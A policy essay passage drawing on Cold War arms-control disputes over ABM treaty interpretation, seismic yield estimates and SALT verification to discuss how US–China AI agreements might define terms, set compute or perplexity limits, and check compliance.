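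Harbour answered with an argument from grammar. In "Tom ate the pies, throwing away their crusts", the phrase after the comma describes Tom, but without the comma it would specify which pies he ate, namely ones that throw away their own crusts. Article II has the comma, so its list describes ABM systems as they stood in 1972 and does not restrict the term. Statement D also calls the future devices "ABM systems", which makes it hard to argue that the term excludes them. And it refers to Article III, which covers fixed sites on land, where the treaty did allow both sides to test new devices. Its mention of devices "created in the future" therefore need not permit testing them in space.

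Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, found the text less clear. He thought that the drafters could have written "including" if they had meant an open list, and that "currently consisting of" was ambiguous. He still favoured the narrow reading, because a treaty of unlimited duration could hardly end an arms race if it covered only the technology of 1972. John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser in 1972, noted that the broad reading implied a bargain in which the Soviet Union gave up the conventional defences it was good at building and left the United States free to develop the exotic ones in which it led.

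The record of the talks was also evidence against Sofaer's reading. An American memorandum records Viktor Karpov, a Soviet negotiator, agreeing in September 1971 that the wording of Article V meant "any type of present or future components". The published notes contain no such statement. They do include the exchange about mobile launchers, and a similar one about lasers would have left Sofaer very little room to argue. The Americans had a secret laser programme and orders not to discuss particular technologies, which may be why nobody asked for one.

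The wording of Article V also differed between the two languages, with "develop" in English and создавать (sozdavat), "to create", in Russian. In 1972 Smith told the Senate that the ban on development began with field testing of a prototype. A prototype can be created before it is field tested, so the Russian verb seems to apply earlier. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* traced the distinction between permitted and banned work to the Soviet process for developing weapons, which had its own terms for each stage. It found that the definition Moscow was proposing would have banned building and testing even models and mock-ups of space-based systems.

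By the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the superpowers were interpreting the ABM treaty in opposite ways. Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory. Shultz said this was "a proposal to change the ABM treaty", not to interpret it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. He had some justification, because no clause in the treaty mentions laboratories.

### The Senate's condition

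Shultz limited the damage eight days after McFarlane's interview by announcing that the broad reading was "fully justified" but that the question was "moot", because SDI would keep to the restrictive one. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, called the new reading "deliberate deceit", although his own government was building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the treaty forbade.

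Some of the new reading's supporters argued that Moscow was the side that had changed. The CIA's *ABM Treaty Interpretation* contains draft findings by the minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who believed that the Soviet Union had always considered such testing open to itself and had pressed the restrictive reading on Washington only since March 1985. But a Soviet general had said publicly in April 1983 that Article V banned lasers and beam weapons in space. According to Irish, Richard Perle, the Pentagon official whose office had started the reinterpretation, said yes when asked whether the Soviet Union now had the same freedom, which counts in his favour on the test of whether a government applies its reading to its rival.

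Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, published a detailed study of the evidence in 1987. Both governments had kept to the narrow reading since 1972, and such practice carries weight under Article 31. The Nixon administration had also presented the treaty to the Senate that way. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had stated in writing in 1972 that the ban on developing space-based systems applied to lasers, and Senator James Buckley had voted against the treaty for that reason. Sofaer withdrew his claim that the Senate's record supported him and blamed "young lawyers" on his staff for the mistake.

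He then argued that the record hardly mattered. According to Biden and Ritch's *The Treaty Power* (1989), the final form of his doctrine held that an explanation given to the Senate bound the president only if the Senate had "generally understood" it, "clearly intended" it and "relied upon" it. Biden, then a senator, led the opposition to the doctrine, so his account is partisan, but its main objection is sound. Senators rarely write down what nobody disputes, so the points that everyone took for granted at ratification would be the easiest for a later president to change.

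Sofaer's side replied that the United States might end up with two treaties, a strict one it had explained to its own Senate and a looser one that bound its rival. Biden and Ritch say that nobody produced a real example. The heavy missile case comes close, because in 1972 members of Congress heard a tighter rule than Moscow had accepted. Officials can prevent this by telling the legislature exactly what the other side has agreed to. Freeing the president from what officials told the legislature would only make a second misunderstanding more likely.

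The Senate got its chance in 1988, when Reagan needed its consent to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. On 26 May it voted 72 to 27 to attach Biden's condition, which required the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it when the Senate gave its consent. The evidence for that understanding was the text and what the president's representatives authoritatively told the Senate about its meaning. A president who wanted a different interpretation would need the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol, or an act of Congress. Reagan wrote afterwards that such a condition could not alter the Constitution, and Nunn replied that a president could not change the law by letter, in this case or any other.

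The condition binds only the American government. Moscow did not have to agree to it and could not enforce it. In the ABM case, Congress's control of the budget probably did more than any doctrine to limit testing, because a 1987 defence law blocked the tests that only the broad reading would have allowed.

The quarrel also made later treaties harder to conclude. The Senate demanded the whole negotiating record of the INF Treaty, though The Foreign Service Journal (2012) doubts that any senator read it. A senator wrote in The New York Review of Books that Sofaer and Nunn had both relied on the secret ABM record and that it had settled nothing. A published note is far more useful than a secret archive because both governments and both publics can see it at the time.

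### When vagueness is worth it

The case for deliberate ambiguity is that negotiators can rarely settle everything, and what they do settle may be worth having. If Smith had held out for a definition of "heavy", there might have been no limit on silos and no freeze on the number of launchers. A gap can also keep talks going. At the Washington summit of December 1987, the two leaders promised to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972", which each could read in his own way, and they signed the INF Treaty at the same meeting. Later negotiators can fill a gap in calmer times, as they did for heavy missiles in SALT II. In the 1990s Washington and Moscow drew up agreed statements on short-range missile defences because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation* explains, the ABM Treaty did not precisely distinguish them from the systems it limited.

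But until an ambiguity is resolved, each side plans on its own reading. According to a Soviet paper in the University of Maryland Digital Archive, the two sides read the 1987 formula differently. They had agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for a fixed period. Moscow thought that when the period ended, each side would simply regain its right to withdraw, while Washington thought each could then start deploying large-scale defences. Ambiguity also hurts people who were not at the negotiations. The negotiators of 1972 knew that "heavy" had no agreed meaning, but voters and most senators found out only when the SS-19 appeared.

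Whether the bargain is a good one seems to depend on whether the gap is on record, as it was in the Shanghai Communiqué's separate paragraphs, and on how soon somebody will want to do the disputed thing. The Soviet Union was testing the SS-19 within a year, so the vagueness about "heavy" delayed the dispute very little. Lasers in orbit were decades away, and uncertainty about them did no harm for thirteen years. But a long delay has a drawback, because by 1985 people who had not been at the talks were interpreting the text.

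The US–China understandings on AI are weak both in recording what was not agreed and in settling who may interpret the text. The two governments have published separate accounts but no list of their differences. Within months of a summit, a developer can release a model that raises new questions about what "human control" means.

### Summit readouts as notes nobody exchanged

The SALT notes show how little the AI summits have put on paper. The sample wording in the last column is invented.

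| Kind of note | Closest thing after the 2026 summits | What a proper one might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed statement | None | "SI" in the American text and 人工智能 in the Chinese text have the same meaning. |
| Common understanding | The nearly matching September lines on the dialogue and the incident channel | One side states that a decision to use nuclear weapons includes the choice of targets, and the other confirms it. |
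| Unilateral statement | Bessent's account of Shenzhen on CNBC | The United States would consider a major operation that no person ordered inconsistent with the Shenzhen understanding. |

The present record is weaker than even the last row suggests. Smith read his definition of a heavy missile to Semenov, who could accept it, reject it or stay silent, and the notes recorded the result. Bessent gave his reading on television, and as far as the public record shows, nobody has put it to Beijing in writing. Doing so would take one page. If China confirmed it, the two countries would have a common understanding. If China refused or did not reply, American planners would at least know not to rely on it, provided they did not repeat Kissinger's mistake of telling Congress that they could.

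A new administration could change the American reading far more easily than Reagan's could. Sofaer faced a ratified text, thirteen years of practice, and Laird's written answer to the Senate. A lawyer who wanted to narrow the Shenzhen understanding in 2029 could choose the weakest of three versions given in one interview. The 1988 condition would not prevent this, because it protects what the Senate heard when it consented to a treaty, and the Senate has consented to nothing on AI. It has not consented even to the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which Biden agreed with Xi. Since 2023 American law has required the State Department to send Congress the texts of significant non-binding instruments, but the Shenzhen understanding may have no text.

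China's reading can change with even less notice, since no legislature there can hold Xi to an earlier explanation. The main safeguard is that Chinese officials repeat set phrases precisely, so specialists would probably notice if they replaced 控制 with a weaker term, though they would not learn why.

The two governments also have to agree on who may interpret the text. The ABM Treaty had a consultative commission for such questions, but the United States announced its new interpretation on television. The US–China AI dialogue could take on the commission's task, with a rule that each government tell the other there about any new interpretation before announcing it or acting on it. Each would keep the right to interpret its own commitments.

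The lesson of the ABM Treaty's phrase "currently consisting of" is that drafters should define AI by what it does and introduce any list of examples with "including", because a closed list of today's systems would soon be out of date.

Vague statements also need a withdrawal clause. The ABM Treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice, and in 2001 George W. Bush's administration used that clause instead of reviving the broad reading, which President Bill Clinton's administration had dropped. According to the National Security Archive, Bush and his advisers openly acknowledged that their missile defence plans violated the treaty. Russia disliked the decision but had no reason to call it deceptive. None of the AI statements of 2026 has such a clause, so a government that no longer likes one of them can only ignore it or reinterpret it.

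## Set limits that both sides measure the same way

A numerical limit should cause fewer disputes than a word like "heavy" or "control" if both sides measure it the same way. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT or roughly ten Hiroshima bombs, and the figure meant the same in English and Russian. But the two governments had no agreed way to measure explosions on each other's territory, and in the 1980s Washington repeatedly accused Moscow of exceeding the limit when Moscow was very probably complying.

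The 150-kiloton limit came out of a hurried bargain. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 after hearing overnight that the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits.

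### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does. Its fastest waves, called P waves, travel through the planet as sound travels through air, and instruments thousands of kilometres away record them. A seismologist measures the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds, divides it by the time the wave takes to complete one cycle, takes the logarithm and adds a correction for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude. The seismologist then converts magnitude into yield, the energy released, with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield:

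magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The problem was the constants a and b. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, explains that American analysts had fitted them to American tests, mainly in Nevada, and to French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits waves well. An explosion there therefore looked much larger from a distance than an equal one in Nevada.

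The US government kept its own constants secret. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. For Nevada, suppose that b is the same and a is lower by 0.35, the correction that the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used in calculations that the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons then has a magnitude of

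4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150) = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082

An analyst who puts 6.082 into the Nevada formula gets

log₁₀(yield) = (6.082 − 4.10) ÷ 0.75 = 2.643, so yield ≈ 440 kilotons

A legal test appears to have nearly three times the permitted yield. The result does not depend much on the simplification. The Nevada formula that Khalturin and colleagues quote has a slightly steeper slope (3.92 + 0.81 log yield) and gives about 467 kilotons. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) contains another pair of formulas, which give about 420 kilotons.

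Because the scale is logarithmic, even a small leftover error matters:

| Part of the 0.35 difference left uncorrected | What a true 150 kilotons appears to be |
|---|---|
| 0.35 (no correction) | 439 kilotons |
| 0.175 (half corrected) | 257 kilotons |
| 0.10 | 204 kilotons |
| 0.05 | 175 kilotons |
| 0 | 150 kilotons |

### Half a correction

American scientists had known about the problem since at least 1965, when the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula estimated its yield at 300 kilotons. But when the two governments began observing the 150-kiloton limit in the spring of 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above it. Jimmy Carter's administration complained privately, and Moscow denied the charge.

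In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that Soviet readings needed a correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet explosion. If the full correction was 0.35, a legal 150-kiloton test would still have read as about 257 kilotons after the half-size correction. The government raised the correction several times over the next decade. Because of the secrecy, we can't tell how much error remained in any given year, but the table shows that an error of 0.1 would have been plenty to sustain a charge of cheating.

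The panel's caution made sense for military planning, where underestimating a rival's bombs is worse than overestimating them. It was a poor basis for an accusation, because the panel had deliberately biased every estimate towards finding a violation. Readers of a president's report to Congress cannot tell that a number in it includes a safety margin added years earlier.

In March 1987 Reagan told Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found little evidence for this. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, and the same method put about as many American tests above it. Sykes and colleagues calculated that the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 averaged 149.7 kilotons. Statisticians at the Lawrence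 Livermore laboratory, which designed American warheads and had no obvious reason to favor Moscow, also found the Soviet pattern consistent with the limit.

The accusers could point to one odd fact, that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site grew markedly after the treaty's first two years. Some analysts thought the cheating began then, but the Soviet Union may simply have moved its larger tests to that site from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site.

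Officials also misunderstood random error, which scatters readings on both sides of the true value. They described the uncertainty in seismic estimates of Soviet yields as a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. A Pentagon official told the Senate in 1987 that a test measured at 150 might therefore, "with 95 percent probability", be as high as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of reading as 150 or below. A country that cheated could not count on a low reading, since the same scatter might make 300 look like 600. Scatter could also make a compliant country appear to cheat. If a country conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92 percent chance that at least one would read as 225 or more.

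Systematic error shifts every yield estimate in the same direction. With the right formula, half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would be estimated as over the limit. If an uncorrected error of 0.1 magnitude units inflated the estimates, about four in five would be. Averaging more tests reduces the random scatter but not this error, so the false case for a violation looks stronger with each year of tests.

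### The remedy that waited for ratification

The negotiators of 1974 had foreseen this. A protocol to the treaty required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two past explosions for every geologically distinct part of its test sites, so that the other could work out a local formula. But the exchange would happen only when the treaty came into force, and the Senate held back its consent partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The governments did not exchange the data that could have improved those measurements until June 1988, fourteen years after the signing.

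The Reagan administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and technicians use the rate at which the cable shortens to calculate the speed of the shock and then the yield. The administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. But for a test of about 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismic methods would work just as well once they were calibrated for the Soviet site.

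Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed a complete test ban had an interest in keeping doubts about seismic monitoring alive. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for such a ban, so the account is partisan, but some testimony from the other side supports it. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues because time spent on it would hold off demands for a complete ban.

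In July 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed that each country measure explosions at the other's site by both methods. A government that had been cheating would have been foolish to suggest this, because a correct formula for the Kazakh site would also apply to recordings of earlier tests.

This led to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which Soviet scientists attended an American test in Nevada on 17 August and Americans attended a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American CORRTEX equipment reportedly measured the Nevada test at between 155 and 163 kilotons, over the limit, while Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. An American ambassador declared the test clearly below the threshold, and the Soviet news agency TASS gleefully reported that American equipment had registered an American "violation". The ambassador was probably right, since a reading of 163 is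 well within the instrument's error for a legal test, but Moscow could have defended most of its own suspect tests in the same way.

In February 1990 the first Bush administration's compliance report dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that past evidence suggested some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. That June, Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol. For any test planned above 50 kilotons, each side could use the cable method at the other's site or take readings from designated seismic stations on the other's territory. The Senate gave its consent unanimously on 25 September. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test on 24 October, seven weeks before the treaty came into force.

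Even a single calibrated formula for Semipalatinsk would have been too crude. In *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, Ringdal and Marshall (1989) compared P waves with another kind of wave that hot rock at depth hardly affects. They found that the south-west and north-east of one Soviet testing area differed by about 0.15 in magnitude. With that difference, an explosion estimated at 150 kilotons in the north-east would be estimated at nearly 240 in the south-west. Later estimates of the gap were smaller. The method does work when applied carefully. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a conference abstract, reports a formula that very closely fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s.

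Bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two sides also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the treaty's limit each year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for talks about them. Without this understanding, each side would have had to respond to the other's accidents by either ignoring the limit or accusing the other of breaking it.

### Counting what a satellite can see

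The missile treaties avoided some measurement problems by counting something easier to observe. A satellite can photograph a silo but cannot show how many warheads the missile inside carries. By the 1970s many missiles carried MIRVs, multiple warheads that could strike separate targets. SALT II therefore used **counting rules**, which assign a number to an object regardless of what it actually contains. If a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them.

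The hardest case concerned 180 Soviet silos near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine. About 60 of them held old single-warhead missiles, but from above they looked like the silos next to them, which held the six-warhead SS-19. Moscow at first objected to counting MIRVed missiles it had not deployed, then gave way, and all 180 counted towards its ceiling of 820 launchers for land-based missiles with MIRVs. The rule overstated the number of MIRVed missiles the Soviet Union had, but it meant that neither side had to argue about what each silo held.

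A counting rule can also be useful when it undercounts. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, a bomber that did not carry long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold. Both sides knew that each could have many more weapons than its official total. But because they used the same rule, they got the same total for each arsenal and had no reason to dispute it.

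SALT II was less successful with its test for a "new type" of missile. It allowed each side one new light ICBM and let both modernise their existing ones. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them) differed by more than 5 percent from that of a missile flight-tested by 1 May 1979. Despite the rule's apparent precision, the treaty contained no table of the old missiles' weights. Its agreed data base listed only numbers of launchers and bombers.

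Moscow named the SS-24 as its one new type. In February 1983 it began testing another missile, the SS-25, and described it as a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. Washington estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was far more than 5 percent above the SS-13's. Moscow answered that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight. Both sides accepted the 5 percent limit but disagreed about the baseline for measuring it. A January 1984 report to Congress called the missile a probable violation, and a report a year later called it a violation. In 1986 the SS-25 was among Reagan's reasons for abandoning SALT II.

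The Americans were probably right this time. Moscow later declared, for START, a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, an increase of 67 percent. START defined throw-weight slightly differently from SALT II, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If both sides had written 600 kilograms into the 1979 data base, Moscow would have had to build a lighter missile, give up the SS-24 or admit to a breach. START's negotiators learned from this, and their treaty included each missile's declared dimensions and weights.

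### A limit of 10²⁶ operations

Washington and Beijing have not announced any numerical limit on AI. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that the letter did not specify how.

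Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the obvious candidate for such a limit, and several laws already use it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses the same number, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. China's rules on generative AI, by contrast, apply to services offered to the public, whatever the size of the model.

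Suppose the two governments agree that no company will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without telling the other side, and a company then builds a model in three steps. It uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. It uses another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards success. It uses 10²⁵ more to run an older model that writes synthetic data, which is practice material for the new one.

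| What "training" includes | Total operations | Against a limit of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8 × 10²⁵ | Under |
| Pre-training and synthetic data | 9 × 10²⁵ | Under |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Over |
| All three | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Over |

A lawyer could defend any row. California's law explicitly adds reinforcement learning and later modifications to the original training run. The preamble to the EU's law also mentions making synthetic data. An engineer who says "the training run" often means pre-training alone. A Chinese company that declared 8 × 10²⁵ and an American official who calculated 1.2 × 10²⁶ could both be sincere, but the official would think the company had cheated. One sentence in the agreement would prevent that misreading.

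No row captures everything. If the synthetic data comes from a rival's model, the new model benefits from all the operations the rival used, but none of them count. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale and call it adversarial distillation. Leaving synthetic data out would favour whichever country's companies use it most, much as the Nevada formula favoured whichever country tested in hot rock. The agreement would also have to say whether failed runs and experiments count, and whether each of five products that a company builds from one pre-trained model inherits the full total.

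The limit also weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations, whereas a kiloton is as destructive today as it was in 1974. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training halved about every eight months. At that pace, two years after the agreement was signed, a company could defeat the limit's purpose while complying with it, by using fewer than 10²⁶ operations to build a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ at the signing.

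Delaying a limit has a drawback too. The test ban took effect almost two years after it was signed, and both sides used that time to test prototypes for the next generation of warheads. Some on the American side were two to seven times larger than the limit would allow. If an AI agreement set a date two years off, companies in both countries would have a strong reason to start their largest training runs at once.

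### Perplexity as a yardstick

One answer to these difficulties is to limit what a model can do, regardless of how its developer made it. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested setting the limits using **perplexity**, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

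Before each word in a passage, a model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Its perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. If a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Perplexity is useful because it falls smoothly as models improve, and because the same test works for a weak model and a very strong one.

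Ordinary tests with right and wrong answers have a maximum score that models can quickly approach. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, and by 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot honestly score much above 93 percent. A treaty limit written as an MMLU score would have stopped distinguishing between models within a few years.

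Four days after OpenAI's proposal, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with others on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better at guessing the next word of a newspaper article, and may even make it worse at that. A company at its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more capable in ways that perplexity does not measure.

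Two countries would also have trouble comparing models by perplexity, even if their companies were honest. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and each company divides text differently. Suppose that on the same passage model A has a perplexity of 8 with tokens that average four letters, and model B has a perplexity of 6 with tokens that average three. A is the better predictor despite its higher perplexity, because it has 3 bits of uncertainty for every four letters, or 0.75 bits a letter, while B has 2.58 bits for every three, or 0.86 bits a letter. An agreement would have to fix the unit, which is easy, and the text, which is harder. A model trained mostly on Chinese would score better on Chinese passages than on English ones, so the choice of passages would affect the comparison. The testers would also need to keep the passages secret, because a model that had seen them in training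 would predict them unusually well.

An AI company with something to hide wants its model to score badly. A country suspected of testing large bombs could not make its rock absorb more energy, but a developer could submit a version of its model that predicts text poorly on purpose. Any measure used to limit AI therefore needs some defence against deliberate failure.

### What outsiders can work out about compute

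Seismologists could estimate the yield of a Soviet nuclear test without Moscow's help. Outsiders can similarly estimate training compute in two ways, if the developer has published a little information. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of chip time and 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and that the model uses 37 billion of its parameters, or internal numbers, on each token.

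A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same total can be estimated from DeepSeek's chip hours, which come to about 10¹⁰ seconds. The chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and training typically achieves perhaps a third of the top speed, which again gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴. But the chip does twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. An analyst who assumed a third of that higher speed would get 6.7 × 10²⁴. An assumption about the chip made in good faith can therefore double the estimate, as an assumption about rock once tripled one. DeepSeek also noted that its hours left out earlier research and experiments.

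Most leading companies publish much less, so outsiders have to start with the buildings. Suppose satellite photographs of a data centre show enough cooling equipment for 140 megawatts. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the building holds some 100,000 chips. If all of them worked on one model for 100 days at a third of their top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would do about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times the limit in the example. If half of them spent 50 days on the model while the others answered customers' questions, they would do about 7 × 10²⁵, which is below the limit. Photographs can therefore give an upper bound on what a site could have trained.

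The fairest definition of training would include reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation as well as pre-training, but it would also be the hardest to observe. Pre-training usually needs many closely connected chips at one or a few sites for weeks. Developers can spread much of the other work over ordinary data centres, where it looks like any other use of AI. SALT's negotiators similarly cared about warheads but settled for limiting launchers, which were easier to count.

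A counting rule could narrow the gap for AI. Each large data centre might count as having used its full capacity on the biggest model trained there, unless the developer produces records showing it used less. As at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, ambiguity would count against the owner, who would then have a reason to clear it up. Companies would dislike this because the records reveal a good deal about how they work.

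Beijing may dislike a shared limit more than Washington does. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel, writing in September 2026, described a proposal for the two countries to declare their compute and pause training by 2029. He warned that China may see such plans as a covert way to contain it and is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control depends on. He also thought China was trying to catch up in nuclear weapons before negotiating limits on them, and might do the same with AI. Even an equal limit affects the two sides differently when one is behind. A high ceiling would bind American companies first and give Chinese companies room to catch up, whereas a freeze at each side's present level would make the American lead permanent.

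One proposed limit has no numerical threshold. In late August 2026, a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV called for distinguishing a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that the two governments agree on a narrow definition of that phrase and use it to decide when to slow development. The word "genuine" is likely to cause trouble because each government would have to judge the other's motives. Kimmel cites the 2015 agreement in which Washington and Beijing promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" giving their companies a competitive advantage. He calls it unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. A list of measurable dangers, such as a model breaking into a defended network unaided in an agreed test, would be much easier to apply.

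The two countries could try out a common measure before either accepts a limit. In 2025 OpenAI published the chip hours used to train one of its open models, as DeepSeek had for V3. Experts from both countries could estimate the compute behind both models, each using their own method, then check their estimates against the companies' records to find out who was wrong and why. Neither model is at the frontier any longer, so their records would reveal less than those of newer models. The exercise would show whether the two sides' estimates differ by 10 percent or by a factor of three, which they should know before anyone writes 10²⁶ into an agreement. The two countries would also have to decide how far a measurement may exceed the limit before it counts as a breach, and review the limit at least once a year.

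## Agree how compliance will be checked and what may stay secret

Experts who agree on a unit still need access to what they are measuring. In 1972 neither superpower would let the other's officials near its missiles, so they agreed that each would check the other with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, and would tolerate being checked the same way.

### The bargain of 1972

Article V of the *SALT I Interim Agreement* and its counterpart in the ABM Treaty protect these sensors, but neither article uses the word "satellite". The United States did not publicly admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978. In 1962 the Soviet Union had asked the United Nations to forbid the practice as espionage, but it dropped the objection once it had spy satellites of its own.

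*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares SALT I with a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers, which had much the same aim. It attributes the different outcomes to better satellites.

The 1972 ban on deliberately hiding things from the other side's satellites had a large exception, because it did not require changes to "current" ways of building or overhauling weapons. A shipyard that had always assembled submarines under a roof could keep doing so, but adding a new roof might be a violation. To judge whether it was, the other side had to know what had been normal in 1972, and it knew only what its satellites had seen. The Americans caused a dispute of this kind when they put shelters over Minuteman silos while working on them. After the Soviets complained, the SALT II negotiators added a sentence banning shelters that impede verification.

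### Missile tests in code

Satellites could count silos but couldn't measure how much a missile weighed, so each side intercepted radio signals from the other's test flights. These signals, called telemetry, carried measurements of the missile's acceleration, fuel flow and steering to engineers on the ground, and anyone with an aerial in the right place could record them. Until the revolution of 1979, American stations in northern Iran could pick up telemetry from Soviet missiles soon after launch.

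Suppose the engine of a missile's last stage pushes with a force of 200,000 newtons, and the missile is accelerating at 80 metres per second per second just before the fuel runs out. Dividing the force by the acceleration gives a mass of 2,500 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 1,500 kilograms, the other 1,000 are the throw-weight. A 2 percent error in the force changes the total by 50 kilograms, which is 5 percent of the throw-weight and the whole margin that SALT II allowed for modernising a missile. An analyst needs both the fuel signals and the acceleration data to be unencrypted.

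The SALT II text, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), let each side send telemetry however it liked, including in code, but barred it from denying the other side data "whenever such denial impedes verification". The negotiators did not list which signals verification required. According to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press report from the time, Soviet negotiators argued that they could encrypt data on accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. The point was fair, but the two sides had already quarrelled over a coded test of the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, in December 1978. Another press report, *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, records that the Americans tried hard in 1979 to define which encryption was forbidden, and that officials in two administrations conceded it was a "judgment call".

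A list would have had a drawback for the Americans too, because naming the signals they needed would have told Moscow which ones they could intercept and what they did with them. When Soviet officials later asked in the Standing Consultative Commission which data the United States lacked, the Americans reportedly refused to say. Neither side would give the answer that might have settled the dispute, because Moscow was hiding its missiles' performance and Washington its listening posts.

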